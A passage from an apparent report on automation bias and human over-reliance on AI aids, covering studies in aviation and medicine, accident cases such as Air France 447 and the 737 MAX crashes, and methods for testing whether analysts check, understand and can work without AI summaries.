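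Professional pilots made the same mistake in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today reports that the warning system displayed a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

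These pilots knew the right procedure but didn't follow it, so an organisation that had only given them the questionnaire would have concluded that they were safe from automation bias. To find out whether people check output, someone has to give them a wrong output and watch what they do.

### When checking is hard work

The students and pilots were busy and had seconds to respond. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), also found automation bias in people who had only one task, contrary to the prevailing view in human-factors research that it depends on juggling tasks. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and checking the aid's answer was complicated. This suggests that an analyst with one summary to read and plenty of time may not be much safer.

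Lyell and Coiera associate the bias with cognitive load, the mental work a decision demands. A student pilot could check an instruction by looking at a gauge, but the analyst who wants to check the sentence "nothing at the plant has changed" has to read forty reports and keep them in mind. She therefore has a strong reason to accept the summary without checking it, even when nothing else competes for her time. Lyell and Coiera also call the literature fragmented and note that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

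*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested the idea directly, with mixed results. Participants prescribed drugs using software that displays an alert when it detects a possible error. They missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong (commission errors) at rates of about 52% to 66% across the conditions. But neither making the prescribing task more complex nor interrupting participants affected these errors, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on mental load. The complexity of the task may matter less than the work of checking the particular answer, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

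Correct alerts also greatly reduced prescribing errors in the study, so switching the software off would have caused harm too. People seem to go wrong because they check less. When alerts are on the screen, they spend less time on drug references, and those who spend less time on them make more omission and commission errors. An organisation can track how much people check without planting any mistakes. If its analysts used to open thirty of the forty reports and now open four, they are depending more on the aid, whether or not it has misled them yet.

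### More accurate aids and the errors that remain

Accuracy builds trust, and people who trust a system more are less likely to detect its failures. When an aid makes fewer errors, people may therefore accept a larger share of them. The invented figures below show how that might change the total number of errors accepted.

| Aid | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Errors accepted |
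|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Improved version | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Much improved version | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The second version makes half as many mistakes as the first, but people accept more mistakes in total because they check much less. People can't accept more mistakes than the aid makes, so even if users of the third version stopped checking altogether, they would accept only ten. A large enough improvement in the aid will therefore always reduce the total, provided the new accuracy also holds on the material that matters.

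The timing of errors may matter as much as their number. Suppose two aids each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 summaries. One makes them steadily, about one in every 20 summaries, while the other is nearly perfect on most days and noticeably bad on a few. Bad days are hard to ignore, so an analyst will probably check carefully for a while after one. The steady aid has no bad days to prompt this extra checking. If she accepts half of the steady aid's mistakes but only 30% of the variable aid's, she will pass 25 errors with the first and 15 with the second, even though the two are equally accurate.

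None of this justifies choosing a less reliable aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found in an experiment that people working on a difficult task gave more accurate answers with a highly reliable aid than with no aid, while an unreliable aid gave them no significant advantage. On an easy task, neither aid made a significant difference. People who follow a good aid most of the time will usually do better than people who don't, even though they are less prepared for the occasions when it is wrong.

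As language models improve, an organisation should expect fewer errors in total, but also expect its staff to catch a smaller share of them. The second change will be easy to overlook because total accuracy will rise. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise, since developers can find and fix obvious ones more easily. An organisation can learn little from a test of last year's model about how its analysts treat the mistakes of this year's, so it needs to repeat the test after a major upgrade and separately report the share of wrong outputs that they accept.

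### Doctors with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experienced people recognise and resist wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, while seeing suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

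| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The most and least experienced groups were less than three percentage points apart when the suggestion was right, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. A department could therefore replace its senior readers with junior ones and see almost no change in its results as long as the aid works.

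According to the review, the comparison is strong because each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, but the figures shouldn't be applied directly to practice. The suggestions were simulated, and an aid that was wrong on 30% of cases would be unlikely to stay in use for long. The 27 radiologists were also split into three groups, so the differences by experience are based on few people.

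Language models write fluently and sound confident whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

A randomised trial in 2025 showed that wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors even when they have been trained in the model's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, along with conventional references. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted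 errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, giving credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the other group.

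These averages understate the drop in accuracy on the flawed cases, because half the cases in that group contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the clean cases, the whole 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three flawed ones, where accuracy must have been about 29 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only around 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

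The trial had no group without advice, so its result can't separate the damage done by wrong advice from the absence of help that correct advice would have given. If the physicians would have diagnosed 75% of the three flawed cases correctly on their own, about 15 of the 29 points would be missing help and about 14 would be damage. The mammography experiment also lacked a group without advice, but the fall to 19.8% is so steep that missing help is unlikely to explain it unless those 12 images were unusually hard.

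People are also poor judges of whether an aid has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. They did not reliably tell when it had helped their reasoning and when it had harmed it. An organisation therefore can't replace a test with a survey that asks staff whether the aid has ever misled them.

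### Recording an answer before and after the advice

To tell whether advice helped or harmed, the tester needs to know what each person would have answered without it. In a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), clinicians wrote a prescription for each of 20 invented cases. They then saw simulated advice, which could be right or wrong, and decided whether to change their prescriptions. The advice improved accuracy in 13.1% of cases. That figure leaves out cases where someone replaced a good prescription with a bad one, so the tester has to record the answers from before and after the advice to count those too.

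An organisation can adapt this to its own work:

1. Collect cases whose correct answers are known, such as old cases that later evidence settled, or folders in which the tester has planted a particular fact.
2. Prepare right advice for some cases and wrong advice for the rest. The wrong advice should resemble mistakes that the aid really makes, because an absurd error is too easy to reject.
3. Give the person the case without the advice and record her answer.
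4. Show her the advice and leave the original material within reach.
5. Record her final answer, and which of the originals she opened.

For the fertiliser plant, the tester could take a folder from a year ago in which one report shows an unusual delivery. The analyst reads the folder and writes down whether the plant's purchases have changed. She then sees a summary that omits the delivery, and can revise her answer. The test avoids Dstl's objection to talk of bias, but only because it deals with a puzzle, in which the delivery is either in the folder or not. It would not show how the same analyst would treat a bad judgement about a government's intentions.

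Suppose a group of analysts completes 100 cases in which their first answer and the advice disagree. The first answer is right in 40 cases, and the advice is right in the other 60.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Switch to the advice | Keep the first answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, wrong advice | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% over-reliance |
| Wrong first answer, right advice | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% under-reliance |

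The analysts started with 40 right answers out of 100. After seeing the advice, they gave up 10 right answers and gained 45, a net gain of 35 that brought them to 75. They could have reached 100 if they had always known when to switch. The 25 they missed are the 10 cases of over-reliance and the 15 of under-reliance.

In all, they switched in 55 of the 100 cases. That total doesn't show whether they relied on the aid wisely. Another group could also switch in 55 cases, 30 where the advice was wrong and 25 where it was right. Its over-reliance would be 75% and its under-reliance 58%, and the advice would have left it with five fewer correct answers. A dashboard showing that staff accept 90% of an aid's suggestions has the same limitation. If 90% of the suggestions are right, staff might be accepting exactly the right ones, or they might be using no judgement at all.

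The tester should also measure how often people change their minds without any advice, because someone may drop a right answer just by looking at a difficult case again. If this happens in 5% of cases without advice, the aid accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points of over-reliance.

Writing down a first answer may also change how people behave. An analyst who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, and she has read the evidence more closely than she would in normal work, where she sees the summary first. The procedure therefore probably underestimates over-reliance in normal work. One way to check is to give a second group the advice from the start and a third group no advice, as Skitka did with her two groups, and compare the groups' final answers.

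### From the test to everyday work

The 35-answer gain applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. A real aid may be wrong far less often, so an organisation has to combine the two reliance rates with its own figures. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *e* the aid's error rate, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate. If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's, the net number of right answers gained in 1,000 cases is

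1,000 × [(1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *u*) − *a* × *e* × *o*].

Suppose analysts are right 80% of the time alone and the aid is wrong on 5% of cases. Suppose also that analysts reject 25% of the correct advice that would fix their mistakes, and accept 25% of the wrong advice they get when they would have been right alone. Over 1,000 cases, they will gain about 143 right answers and lose 10. If the aid is wrong on half the cases, as it might be on material it handles badly, they will gain 75 and lose 100. At these reliance rates, the advice does more harm than good once the aid's error rate passes about 43%.

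The calculation assumes that people treat the aid on the job as they do in the test, but they may not. Someone who gets wrong advice in 40 of 100 test cases will soon become suspicious, and she has much less reason to be on the job, where she might see one mistake in 20. A test with many errors can therefore make people look more careful than they are, for the same reason that people accept more of the mistakes made by a consistently accurate aid. Dratsch and colleagues partly dealt with this by starting with ten correct suggestions. Mixing the wrong advice into a larger number of ordinary cases would be more realistic but would make the test longer.

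Planting mistakes in live work would be even more realistic, but someone would have to track every planted error and remove it before the assessment reached a reader. Missing even one could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

### How many wrong answers a test needs

A small test can easily mislead. If analysts follow wrong advice in two cases out of 20, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could quite plausibly be 2% or 30%. The usual formula for the number of trials needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

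*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a rate of 10% and a margin of five percentage points, the test needs 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0025, or about 140 trials. A trial counts only if the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If the analysts' first answers are right 80% of the time, the tester needs about 175 cases with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in only one case in ten, the whole test needs about 1,750 cases, including those with right advice.

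The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person. A tester learns less from ten trials with one analyst than from one trial with each of ten analysts, because some people nearly always check and others hardly ever do. The commission errors in Skitka's study show how strong this pattern can be. If every student had been 65% likely to follow each wrong instruction, about 8% of them would have followed all six and 11% would have followed two or fewer. In fact, 23% followed all six and 26% followed two or fewer.

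Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how alike one person's responses are. The spread in Skitka's results implies that *r* is roughly 0.2. With ten wrong-advice trials per person, the tester needs about 390 trials instead of 140, or 39 people. Using two trials per person lowers the total to about 170 trials but requires 85 people.

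Few analytic teams have 39 members, let alone 85. A team of 12 who each complete ten wrong-advice trials could estimate a 10% rate only to within about nine percentage points, so it couldn't tell a good result from a mediocre one. It could still detect a serious problem, though. If its members followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, the team would measure a rate of around 65%, give or take 14 points, and its managers wouldn't need a larger sample before acting.

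## Testing whether people understand the system

When an analyst accepts a planted error, her employer learns that she relied on the aid too much, but not whether she misunderstood it. To find out, the employer has to ask what she expects the aid to do and compare her answers with what it does.

### The parts of system understanding

A user can understand one aspect of an aid and badly misunderstand another, so a test should cover each aspect separately. The table shows questions for the analyst who watches the fertiliser plant.

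| What she needs to know | Question for her | A mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| What the aid was built and tested for | On what material did the supplier measure its accuracy? | "On reports like mine," when the supplier used only typed English text |
| What data it sees | Which files in today's folder did it read? | "All of them," when it skipped the scans |
| Which mode it is in | Is it answering from the folder or from the web? | "From the folder," when web search is on |
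| How its confidence relates to its accuracy | How often is it right when it marks a statement "high confidence"? | "Nearly always," when the rate is 80% |
| What its failures look like | What mistakes does it make with delivery records? | "Obvious ones," when it drops whole entries |

People who know a system's test results can still misjudge how well it will work if their workplace differs from the test. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched human specialists under controlled conditions. But it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only when they studied it there.

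An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it marks 50 statements "high confidence" and 40 of them are right. An analyst who takes the label to mean "no need to check" will let ten errors through. Some confidence labels have little basis, because many AI systems lack sound methods for estimating their uncertainty.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest questions that engineers can ask about an AI system's failures. Do the errors follow a persistent pattern? Does the same input always produce the same output? How much does a small change in the input change the output? Does performance decline gradually or collapse near the limits of what the system was designed for? Users could try to answer the same questions about their own tools, although the paper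 presents them as a design method and doesn't test whether they help users.

Its worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing orders to air traffic controllers. If the recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, controllers may stop looking at them, even when they are good. Controllers may also follow the recommendations without understanding them. The same gap in understanding can therefore lead one person to rely on the AI too little and another to rely on it too much.

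### Mode confusion in the cockpit

A mode is a setting that changes what a system does. People make a mode error when they give an instruction that suits one mode while the system is in another. Mode confusion is the wider problem of not knowing which mode is active or what the system will do next.

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that when flexible technology gives people many ways to do a task, they have to know more about the system to choose among them and keep track of which one is active. In an airliner, the flight management system can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

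In the early 1990s, the two researchers tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular routes and six were finishing their training on it. During the flight, the researchers introduced failures and asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

Most pilots handled the routine tasks well, but when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. At that speed, it is still driving the engines towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers may advance again. Of the four who included this step, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if he skipped it.

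The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indicators vanished from the display, but some pilots looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. People are bad at noticing that something has disappeared. The analyst whose summary omits the port report is in a worse position, because the report was never on her screen.

The pilots with regular experience of this kind of automation had flown with it for about 1,000 hours on average, yet they did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. With only six trainees, smaller differences could have gone undetected. Still, the pilots with regular experience had large gaps in their understanding, probably because they could work around them. They could switch to a simpler mode, and the situations that would have exposed the gaps seldom arose.

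Some pilots could state a fact about the automation but failed to use it when they needed it during the flight. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. A written quiz would have missed this problem, just as the questionnaire missed it in the pilots who believed the false fire message. In a later simulation on the more advanced Airbus A320, pilots still made mode errors.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the Airbus A330's computers detected inconsistent speed readings, they disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode with fewer protections, in which the pilots could stall the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep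 and the wings lose lift.

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying. One pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The French investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood what had failed.

The cockpit messages listed the consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none identified the conflicting airspeed readings that had caused them. The pilots also had no direct display of the angle of attack, which triggers the stall warning.

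The pilots had some of the information they needed. They noticed and called out the loss of the speed readings, but didn't connect it to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They may also have mistaken the stall for flying too fast. A stalling A330 shakes, and some of their training material also wrongly associated the shaking with excessive speed. Steering bars on the display kept disappearing and coming back, and may have made the nose-up inputs look correct.

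The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle readings and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could bring the readings back and restart the warning, while raising the nose could stop it. On at least two occasions the pilot appears to have responded to the returning warning by pulling up. Anyone who judged his actions by the warning would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose was the right response.

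The pilot's inputs were excessive, so poor manual flying contributed too. But it is hard to call this skill atrophy, because neither co-pilot had practised manual flying at high altitude, and they seem never to have acquired the skill. An internal Air France review had found that some of its long-haul pilots flew poorly, which could reflect atrophy elsewhere in the airline, but it doesn't show that these two had once flown better. The investigators also found that other crews had failed to react to similar stall warnings and had tended to treat them as false, which suggests that training and design were as much at fault as the individuals.

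### The two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model that tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

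On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly countered. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and pilot training. The aircraft also lacked an alert that should have shown when the two angle sensors disagreed. KNKT concluded that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. Experience of earlier 737s could even have misled them. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was operating.

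The crew also had signs of the problem that they didn't connect. The standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without command, would have stopped MCAS. But the bad sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to KNKT, these alerts obscured the problem, and the noise of the shaking column may have masked the sound of the wheel that turns when the stabiliser moves.

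Boeing had tested how pilots would respond, but left out much of what made the emergency confusing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes simulator trials in which Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. Boeing didn't simulate the sensor failure behind the movement, so the pilots faced none of the other alerts that failure would have caused. It assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond correctly, within three seconds according to KNKT. An employer would make a similar mistake by showing an analyst one wrong sentence by itself and asking what was wrong with it.

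On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board. This crew had more information because Boeing had described MCAS to every 737 MAX operator four months earlier, according to the NTSB. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's written instructions but had not required formal training.

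The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and the flight data suggest they used them. But MCAS had left the aircraft out of balance, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. The data are consistent with the switches being back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagreed about the cause. Ethiopia's final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributed the crash to repeated MCAS inputs. The NTSB commented that a crew could have recovered by managing the event properly under the existing procedures. Both views could be right, because a design fault can start an emergency that good handling could still end. The crew knew which switches to use, so ignorance of MCAS explains this crash less well than the earlier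 one. Reading about a procedure may not have prepared them to carry it out under such pressure.

Neither 737 MAX crash is good evidence of lost manual skill. At the end of the Lion Air flight, the force on the control column exceeded 100 pounds, well above the regulatory limit of 75. Flight recorder data can show that a pilot handled an aircraft badly, but concluding that he had lost skill would also require evidence that he used to handle it well.

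### Expectations of Tesla's Autopilot

Pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft they fly, but drivers need no such training to use Tesla's Autopilot, even though they must supervise it constantly while it steers and controls speed. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers often learn about such systems by trying them, or from optional notes that come with a software update. The name of a related product, Full Self-Driving Capability, suggests that the car doesn't need a driver.

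In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. In its initial investigations, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. These counts show that misuse happened repeatedly, but they don't show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out how far people drove with it.

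Not all such misuse comes from misunderstanding the system. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use. McNeill presumably understood the product better than almost any customer, so his behaviour looks more like complacency than misunderstanding.

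To tell whether drivers misunderstand Autopilot or ignore limits they know about, a tester could ask them whether the car would brake for a white trailer against a bright sky. Drivers who say yes need to understand the system better. Those who say no but still answer emails at the wheel already understand it, so more facts about Autopilot are unlikely to change what they do.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. The update included no training, and drivers could skip the written summary. When Kahn and colleagues wrote in November 2024, nobody knew whether the update had worked, and the regulator had opened a new investigation. They also cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Someone who moves from one AI model to another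 could make the same mistake.

### Why language models are harder to picture

An autopilot has few enough modes that a determined pilot can learn them all, but a language model accepts any typed request, so users can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. They have to generalise from the answers they have seen, and several features of these models make that unreliable.

AI models' ability is uneven across tasks that look alike, as the experiment with GPT-4 and the consultants showed. A model that can do a difficult task may fail at an easier version of it, which we don't usually expect of a person. An analyst whose AI aid has summarised a long contract perfectly may then trust it with a short delivery table, where it could put a figure in the wrong column.

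A hesitant or muddled passage from a junior colleague suggests that he is unsure of the subject, but the analyst also can't rely on that warning sign with a model whose prose is always smooth.

A model can give different answers to the same question, because developers usually build some randomness into how it chooses its words. A small change in wording can also alter the answer. If the aid answers a question correctly 80% of the time, an analyst who asks three times has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of seeing three right answers. She could easily conclude that it never gets that question wrong.

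Finally, frequent updates can leave a user checking the wrong things. Suppose the analyst has learned that her aid misreads tables, so she checks every table and little else. An update fixes the tables but makes the aid more likely to confuse companies with similar names. If she keeps checking mainly the tables, she may miss the new errors.

Recent experiments in medicine suggest that general teaching about AI doesn't solve these problems. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course but still did worse with planted errors, and the medical students had attended a lecture but still misjudged how the chatbot affected their reasoning. If the students' result holds for experienced staff, people who use an aid may misjudge their own work as well as the aid's.

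An organisation can test how well people judge their own accuracy by asking them, after each set of cases, how many they think they got right. Suppose an analyst working alone guesses 60 out of 100 and scores 62. With the aid, she guesses 90 and scores 78. The aid has raised her score by 16, but she has gone from underestimating it by 2 to overestimating it by 12. She might then skip a second opinion she would have asked for when working alone.

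### A prediction test

The most direct way to test a user's mental model of the aid is to have them predict, case by case, whether the aid will be right. Like the test for over-reliance, this requires cases with known answers, but the user doesn't have to solve them.

1. Collect cases that represent the real work, including the difficult kinds, and run the aid on all of them.
2. Show the user each task with the material she would normally have, and ask whether the aid will get it right.
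3. Show her the aid's answer, but not the correct one, and let her change her prediction.
4. Compare both predictions with the results.

Her first prediction shows whether she knows which tasks the aid handles badly, and her second shows whether she can recognise a bad answer. If she knows the correct answer, the second prediction tests her knowledge of the subject rather than of the aid, so the tester should ask for her reason.

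Suppose the aid is wrong in 15 of 100 cases. The user flags five answers as wrong and trusts the rest.

| | Aid wrong | Aid right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User flags the answer | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| User trusts the answer | 12 | 83 | 95 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

She has spotted three of the aid's 15 errors, or 20%. She has trusted 95 of its 100 answers, as if it were 95% accurate, but its true accuracy is 85%.

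The share of correct predictions would hide how poorly she did. She was right about 86 cases (3 + 83), only one more than the 85 she would have got right by trusting every answer. She does spot errors better than chance, since five flags placed at random would catch fewer than one error on average. But that isn't enough to protect her, because 12 of the 95 answers she trusts are wrong.

Knowing the aid's overall accuracy isn't enough either. A second user who has read the supplier's figures might flag 15 answers at random. His rating of 85% would be correct, but he would catch only about two of the 15 errors. A third user might flag 30 answers and catch 12 of the errors. Her rating of 70% would be much too low, but she would know far better where the errors are. A tester should therefore report both each user's overall rating of the aid and the share of errors they catch.

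The first user's 20% is based on only 15 wrong answers, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the tester would need about 62 wrong answers, which means more than 400 ordinary cases. Adding wrong answers would shorten the test, but the user's overall rating would no longer apply to everyday work.

A tester can learn more from pairs of cases than from a long random list. The tester might present the same delivery record once as typed text and once as a scan, or word the same question in two ways. A user who predicts the same result for the typed and scanned versions doesn't know that the system handles scans differently.

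### How much understanding is enough

The answer depends on what the user does with her predictions. Suppose the organisation can tolerate three errors in every 100 answers, and a user who checks an answer always finds the error. The third user can meet that limit by checking only the 30 answers she flagged, which leaves three errors. The first has to check her five flagged answers and about 71 of the other 95 to do as well. People who understand the system poorly can still use it safely if they check nearly every answer, but then it may save them little time.

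Some argue that users need to know an aid's patterns of error more than its algorithm. The Lion Air flight just before the fatal one supports this view. A different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. They also knew nothing of MCAS, but they recognised the pattern when the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again and they flew by hand to their destination.

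After landing, according to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light. The underlying fault remained, and the next crew died. Knowing the pattern was enough to save the first flight, but it wasn't enough to get the aircraft repaired. A user who can say only that "the aid was odd today" will also struggle to report a fault that endangers her colleagues.

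The pilots in the 737-300 experiment also knew the system mostly as a set of recipes, which worked in standard situations and failed in unusual ones. The researchers therefore recommended that training also give pilots an overview of how the system's parts work together. Such an overview is far simpler than the algorithm. The analyst needs to know that her aid converts files to text, searches that text and then writes a summary. She can then work out that a scan, a photograph or a damaged file might never reach the summary, even if nobody has listed those errors for her.

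More detail about the algorithm often does little to help a user predict a language model's mistakes. The National Academies note that some learning systems reason in ways their own designers don't know, so even an expert often can't predict a model's mistakes from how it was built, and someone has to find them by testing. Technical detail is worth teaching when it changes what the user should do. For example, it would have helped a pilot to know that the A330's stall warning could stop because the aircraft was flying too slowly.

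Lists of known errors go out of date with each update. The National Academies recommend asking users for feedback after software changes and keeping a record of unexpected behaviour. An organisation could also run each new version on a fixed set of test cases before release. It could then tell users which errors no longer occur and which are new, and repeat the prediction test to check whether they understand the changes.

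## Measuring whether unaided skill is declining

An analyst may be good at predicting an aid's mistakes and still be unable to do the work without it. To find out whether her unaided skill has declined, her employer has to switch the aid off, give her cases with known answers and compare her score with one from before she started using it. Even the best-known studies of skill atrophy omit at least one of these steps, which is partly why they disagree about how much skill people lose.

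### Which skills fade first

In a classic 1971 study of forgetting, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, were surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. These thinking skills included remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was abnormal.

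Feedback may explain part of the difference. A pilot who returns to the controls after a long gap can correct his course because a needle moves as soon as he drifts, but he gets no such signal when he forgets a step in a procedure.

The rules for pilots reflect the same difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers. After six months without practice, they are no longer allowed to fly by instruments, which demands more thought.

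Bainbridge's operators lost their smooth handling of the plant, but an analyst's work involves almost no hand-eye skill. It consists of recalling, comparing and noticing, so most of her skills are the kind that fade faster. Unlike the pilots of 1971, she also stays busy all day, which might slow the decline if she follows the aid's work closely enough for it to count as practice.

A person may not notice her own skill declining, because her finished work stays good as long as the aid contributes to it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested how well scores earned with AI available predict unaided performance. They had 124 adults use clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then in a 20-minute middle period, and then alone again. In the middle period, 82 of them could give up points to have a simulated AI reveal where an object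 belonged. When the researchers used scores from that period to predict the final ones, they overestimated the people who had used AI by 0.22 correct objects a minute, or about 6%, and slightly underestimated everyone else. The whole session took about an hour, so the error could be much larger for someone who has relied on an aid for two years.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether people who supervise automation every day keep the skills it has taken over. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator at NASA. A second pilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

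The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of the 16 said that they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When they flew an arrival without either, they deviated from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities, from the altitude five times and from the speed seven times. With full automation, they deviated zero, one and four times respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

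A tester can easily mistake poor system understanding for lost skill. When the pilots had to abandon a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with all automation off. Casner and colleagues saw a similar pattern during arrival and suspected that pilots might not fully understand the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. A tester who switched off only the autopilot might have concluded that the pilots had lost their manual flying skills.

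Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing with no errors. They still remembered how to use the older equipment, since 15 tuned the radio beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misidentified the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and four never started a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

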